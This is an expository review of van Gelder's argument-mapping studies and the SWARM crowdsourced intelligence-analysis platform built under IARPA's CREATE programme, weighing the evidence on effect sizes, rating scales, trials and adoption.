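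Van Gelder may well have been right about those studies. But if every weak result can be attributed to too little practice, no result could count against the method. To make his claim testable, he would have to say in advance how many hours of practice are enough.

The Melbourne software recorded how long each student used it, and the 2004 paper reported a correlation of 0.31 between hours of use and improvement. Time on the software accounted for about a tenth of the variation in students' gains. In the 2002 class, the heaviest users averaged 17 hours and gained 6.4 questions, while the lightest averaged 3 hours and gained 3.2. Gains did not rise steadily with hours, since the group just above the lightest gained only 1.6. Each group had 10 to 13 students. All of this practice involved mapping, so the results cannot show how much students would have gained from the same hours of work without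 maps.

The study by Cullen and colleagues had the same problem. Its students were supposed to spend at least ten hours a week analysing arguments and received individual written feedback, while the comparison group had no training in argument analysis. The researchers wrote that they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams.

A better test would give both groups the same exercises and feedback but have only one of them draw maps. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* describes a trial close to this, in which 81 psychology students learned mapping, learned to write outlines or served as controls. But with about 27 students in a group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of around 0.8 standard deviations, and the extra benefit of a map over an outline is likely to be much smaller. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012), in *An evaluation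 of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, compared an online mapping course with no instruction, so their study cannot separate the effect of drawing maps from that of the exercises and feedback.

### Beyond the test

The California test does not resemble the mapping exercises, so students who did better on it had learned something more general than how to draw maps. But it may not be a very good test. Cullen and colleagues cite research showing that its questions do not measure one thing consistently and that its two versions share some items. They also cite a 2013 report by Thomason and others, in which students took both tests and their gains on the LSAT questions were a third as large as on the California test. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concluded that most critical thinking tests fall short of professional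 standards, and that even the reliable ones may mostly measure intelligence or careful reading.

These flaws probably don't explain the whole Melbourne result, because the comparison classes took the same test and gained much less. But they make the 0.8 figure a doubtful guide to how much better the students would reason about a contract or a medical decision. The Princeton essays were closer to ordinary work, but they were still written for a philosophy course.

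Van Gelder had another reason for wanting people to use maps. In October 2013 he discussed argument mapping and "intelligence amplification" in an interview, Ford (2013), *On Douglas Engelbart, Intelligence Amplification and Argument Mapping*. Engelbart was an American computer pioneer who wanted computers to extend people's mental abilities. In a 1962 report he imagined a machine that would draw the structure of an argument once the user had marked how its steps were connected.

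In the 2015 review, van Gelder similarly suggests that mapping software helps because it makes up for weaknesses in how people naturally think, is easier to use than ordinary prose for handling an argument, and sits between everyday language and formal logic. If so, people should reason better while using a map, whether or not they improve permanently. The California and LSAT tests do not measure this benefit, because students take them without the software.

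## What did the SWARM project and the Hunt Lab achieve?

Unlike the argument-mapping courses, the SWARM project tested people while they used its software. In its main study, professional intelligence analysts wrote much better-reasoned reports on the SWARM platform than with their usual methods. But the researchers who ran the study had also built the platform, and a much smaller trial found no clear gain. It is also unclear whether the better-reasoned reports were more often correct.

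### What CREATE asked for

In 2016 IARPA invited proposals for CREATE. According to the Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, IARPA wanted an online system that would greatly improve reasoning in intelligence analysis. Each system had to combine crowdsourcing, in which many people contribute to a task, with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making analysts' reasoning explicit. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who led a rival team at Syracuse University, told the US government technology site GCN that the existing techniques could be "kludgy and clunky".

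IARPA chose four university teams to share more than US$100 million. The University of Melbourne announced in *Melbourne awarded up to $US19m for Intelligence research* (2017) that its share would be up to US$19 million. It probably received less, because the programme ended early.

IARPA funded four different approaches because nobody knew which would work. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes them. Boicu, Marcu and colleagues built the George Mason University system, which helped analysts break a hypothesis into smaller ones and judge how probable each was. Monash University's team had analysts build networks of causes and probabilities, then used repeated rounds of feedback to bring a group to consensus. Syracuse set out to test existing techniques to find the most effective. Melbourne's platform let people write reports together with very little training.

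Van Gelder had spent years getting people to diagram their arguments, but SWARM let users write ordinary reports and made diagrams optional. This was practical because the evaluators relied on volunteers. Boicu and colleagues thought it would be hard to teach volunteers the George Mason or Monash method in a couple of hours.

Van Gelder also hoped to use the platform outside intelligence work. He thought a tool good enough for public arguments about climate change would also be better for analysts. The team's first pilot was about whether Shakespeare wrote the plays attributed to him.

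### Contending Analyses

Wright (2020), in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, a Melbourne thesis that van Gelder co-supervised, described how people use the platform. The screen shows the problem on the left, the team's drafts and source material in the middle, and a chat on the right. Everyone has an anonymous animal username, such as "quokka46", so that people can criticise a colleague's work more freely. The team then follows the technique that van Gelder and his colleagues called Contending Analyses:

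1. Members read the problem, share useful material and discuss it.
2. Several of them draft their own analyses, using whatever methods they like.
3. Other members comment on the drafts and rate them for qualities such as logic, evidence and attention to alternatives. Nobody can rate a report they helped to write.
4. The team chooses the best draft, improves it and submits it.

The Hunt Lab expected a core group within a team of 5 to 50 people to do most of the writing, while others found sources, gave feedback or edited.

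In *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, Saletta, Kruger and colleagues (2020) studied in detail one exercise from January 2018, in which 34 trainee analysts from an Australian government agency worked in two teams on a fictional bombing in Central Asia. The teams had to recommend whether to hold, question, watch or release each of four suspects. In the chat, the trainees kept proposing short stories about what a suspect might have done and why, then checking them against the evidence. The researchers argued that this storytelling was part of how the teams reasoned. They did not compare these teams with any that reasoned differently, so the study cannot show whether the stories improved the reports.

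Van Gelder told GCN in 2017 that "the main objective of the platform is not rational consensus". He wanted a well-reasoned analysis, which he said "requires ongoing disagreement". A group that agrees early may stop looking for evidence against its view. If several drafts are still competing, the team can still see the alternatives, and each writer has a reason to look for hidden assumptions in the other drafts.

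The team submits only one report, so the disagreement has to end. The technique therefore depends on members being able to tell which draft is best.

### The 2020 study

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence for the platform. The study compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports the same analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. The platform reports were better reasoned, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.37. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average platform report would score higher than about 91% of the others.

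This is larger than the gains from the argument-mapping courses, but the two are not comparable, because those gains were improvements by individual students, while the SWARM study measured the quality of a group's report.

Van Gelder and colleagues called the result "early support" for combining crowdsourcing with structured techniques, which seems about right. His co-authors included de Rozario, who was responsible for the platform's technical side, and Richard Sinnott, whose group delivered it. They tested the platform as a whole, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from Contending Analyses and how much from anonymity or writing in a shared space.

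Outside testers from the forecasting company Good Judgment and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory set the same problems for all four CREATE systems and for two comparison systems based on Google Docs. But Boicu and colleagues explained that the volunteers chose which system to use for each problem. If keener or more able people preferred one system, it would look better than it was.

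Wright ran a much smaller trial at an Australian government workplace with intelligence functions. Two teams of seven each solved one problem with their normal methods and another on SWARM. Experts then scored the four reports out of 24:

| Team | Normal methods | SWARM |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 7 |

Wright found no substantial improvement from using the platform. Four reports are far too few to overturn the larger study, and the two problems may not have been equally hard. But the trial suggests that having the software does not always make a team do better.

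The teams were also poor judges of their own work. Team B gave its SWARM report 91 out of 100 on the platform's built-in rating, and the experts gave the same report 7 out of 24. Team A gave its report 85, and the experts gave it 12. Each of these ratings came from only four or five people, and Wright saw participants manipulate the system late in the exercise to get their report to the top. Unreliable ratings are a serious problem for Contending Analyses, which uses them to choose between drafts.

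### How do you score a report?

The US intelligence community has an official scale for rating reports, based on the nine standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive was part of the reforms that followed the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The standards cover such things as describing sources properly, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. Raters score eight of them from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), so the highest possible total is 24. The other standard, accuracy, has labels but no numbers.

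SWARM used this scale in research exercises and added up the ratings. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), van Gelder acknowledged this while listing the scale's problems. He thought the standards reflected decades of experience, but he was less sure that raters could apply them well.

One of his concerns was that a high total can hide a serious flaw. A report that is excellent on seven of the scored standards but poor in logic still gets 21 out of 24, although a reader would be unwise to trust its conclusion. Multiplying the ratings would give that report zero, but it would also give zero to a well-argued report with no useful charts, since visual information is one of the standards. Mark Burgman, van Gelder's collaborator, suggested using rules instead, though somebody would still have to decide what they should be. For example, a rule might require a report to be excellent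 in logic and at least good in everything else to count as excellent overall.

Van Gelder also worried that raters might apply the standards mechanically. A tired rater can easily check whether a report separates its evidence from its assumptions, but will find it much harder to judge whether the report identifies the assumptions that matter. Some standards also overlap. An analyst who argues that one explanation fits the evidence best has to consider the alternatives, so the same work can earn points for both logic and alternatives.

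SWARM's platform asks members to rate each other's drafts on similar qualities, including evidence, logic and alternatives, so some of the gain on such a scale could come from reminding writers what raters look for. A reminder to consider alternatives might improve a report, but it could also produce reports that only look more rigorous.

Raters often disagree, too. SWARM's research suggested that a single rater's scores were unreliable, but that combining scores from three independent raters gave reasonably consistent results. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reported two experiments in which even basic training made raters more consistent and brought their scores closer to those of experts. The experts had helped to develop the test problems, and van Gelder described them as members of the SWARM team. The results also varied considerably with the method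 of combining the ratings.

Van Gelder later worked on a different approach with a large group that included Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues studied a method in which raters choose between pieces of reasoning. Raters don't have to decide what a score of 2 means, but they can still prefer an argument that only looks better.

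### Better reasoned or correct?

An analyst can weigh the evidence carefully and still reach a false conclusion because an important source lied, or reason badly and guess correctly. Good reasoning should still lead to more correct answers over many reports, but this has to be tested.

Marcoci and colleagues identified three assumptions behind the US standards: that different raters could apply the standards consistently, that the standards captured good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Their experiments gave some support to the first two, and they left the third for a later study.

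Wright's version of the scale did score accuracy, and the experts in Wright's trial rated all four reports "good" on it. One of them scored only 7 overall and was "poor" on half of the criteria. Four reports are too few to prove much, but in this trial a low score for reasoning did not mean a low score for accuracy.

The 2020 effect of 1.37 is therefore a result about reasoning. To find out whether SWARM makes analysts right more often, researchers would need many questions whose answers can be checked, such as forecasts.

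### The early end of CREATE

SWARM was probably the only one of the four projects that IARPA selected for the second phase. The Hunt Lab says it was, and that SWARM's own testing had by then shown a gain of more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions". Wright gives the same account, but relies on the SWARM project for it. IARPA's page on CREATE does not list the teams that advanced, though SWARM is the only system it gives as an example of the programme's value.

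CREATE began in January 2017. IARPA planned three phases over four and a half years, but the programme ended in February 2020, before the third phase. Neither IARPA nor Wright gives a reason. Agencies stop research programmes for many reasons, including budgets and changes in priorities, so the early end is only weak evidence that the platform had failed.

In April 2020, about 100 researchers from eight leading Australian universities used the SWARM platform to work out what might happen if the government relaxed its COVID-19 social distancing rules. In three weeks they produced a report, "Roadmap to Recovery", which went to the health minister and the chief medical officer at the end of the month.

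This shows that a large group of experts could use the platform to finish an urgent report. But nobody had a second group write the same report with ordinary tools, so it is impossible to say how much SWARM helped.

### The Hunt Challenge

In 2020 the Hunt Lab also ran the Hunt Challenge, a competition on the platform for 415 people. It had 13 teams from the public and seven from government bodies and companies. The teams solved a new problem each week, beginning with a terrorist threat in South-East Asia and a forecast of pirate attacks. After two weeks the lab put 97 of the most active members of the public into five "super-teams". These competed with the organisations on a case of corporate espionage and a kidnapping and murder in Melbourne.

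In Wright's results, the public teams did better on average in both halves:

| Problems | Public teams | Organisation teams |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 19.05 | 17.45 |
| Last two (super-teams) | 21.80 | 18.63 |

Van Gelder and colleagues had also compared professional analysts with the public on the platform, as a secondary question in their 2020 study. The Hunt Challenge was not a fair contest between the two groups, though its results might suggest that interested amateurs can match professionals. About 63% of the public participants had used SWARM before. Fewer than half of the people in the organisation teams had worked in intelligence or a related field, and almost half of one team never took part. Some said their employers had not given them enough time. The pandemic then caused two organisation teams to withdraw.

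The public teams also varied a lot, with ten points between the best and the worst. The super-teams had an advantage because the lab had chosen their members for how much they had contributed. Every team used SWARM, so the competition could not test whether the platform improved their reports.

### Why agencies might not use it

Wright concluded that cultural and technical problems would prevent intelligence teams from adopting SWARM for everyday work unless it was developed further. Some of these problems came from the features that van Gelder's team thought made SWARM work.

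Contending Analyses needs several people to draft answers to the same question. Some analysts in the workplace trial saw this as duplicated effort and said they would never put seven people on such a problem. An agency with plenty of other work could reasonably prefer a decent report from two analysts to an excellent one from seven. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the quality of the reports with the hours spent on them.

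Anonymity was unpopular as well. The analysts already knew each other, and some felt the usernames undid the working relationships they had just built. Agencies also need to know who made a judgement and why, in case someone investigates it later. The anonymity hardly lasted, and two participants asked for new usernames within minutes because colleagues had worked out who they were.

Many people found the chat overwhelming. One team of seven sent 869 messages while working on a single problem, and both teams in the trial eventually gave up on the chat and arranged to meet in person. Other users lost work in the shared editor or wanted to see who had changed what. Most respondents to the Hunt Challenge's exit survey had also used other tools, such as Excel and Word, so an agency would have to connect SWARM to its existing systems.

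Wright thought the platform was more immediately useful for training. Most of the survey's respondents felt they had improved at using structured techniques and spotting assumptions, and 71 of 87 members of the public had become more interested in a career as an analyst. But only 106 of the 415 participants completed the survey, and people who enjoyed the competition were probably more likely to do so.

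### The Hunt Lab's research and teaching

The Hunt Lab grew out of SWARM, and van Gelder probably founded it between 2017 and 2019. Wright says the lab developed the platform in 2017, but the university's announcement that February mentions only the SWARM team. Wright also cites material the lab released in 2019, although Saletta and colleagues still gave the SWARM Project as their affiliation in January 2020.

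One of the Hunt Lab's larger projects was a report on analytic rigour, which intelligence agencies often ask for but have rarely defined well. The lab consulted a panel of analysts, academics and other specialists using a modified, online version of the Delphi method. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. This often brings their views closer together, and Monash had used the method in CREATE to reach consensus. Although the lab's own technique relied on disagreement, consensus suited this project because a definition is more useful if people agree on it.

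The lab has since moved into broader subjects, including disinformation, grand strategy (how a country uses all its resources to pursue long-term aims) and thinking about possible futures. In 2025 it planned to teach an undergraduate subject called "Grand Strategy and Analysis", a core part of a new science degree related to AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The lab also sells training to governments and businesses. According to its 2026 description, it was still developing a graduate certificate in intelligence and security studies. The description did not mention SWARM.

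### Artificial intelligence

In 2017 van Gelder and de Rozario published "Pursuing Fundamental Advances in Reasoning" in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. CREATE aimed for similar advances, but in human reasoning.

That April, van Gelder told GCN that SWARM would include "deliberation analytics", software that would run in the background, profile each person's strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and help form teams that worked well together. People would still do the analysis. Wright reports that Sinnott and others on the project later made it a design principle that the platform should not replace or automate human reasoning. The lab, which van Gelder no longer directs, now includes ways of "augmenting human analysis with AI" among its research methods.
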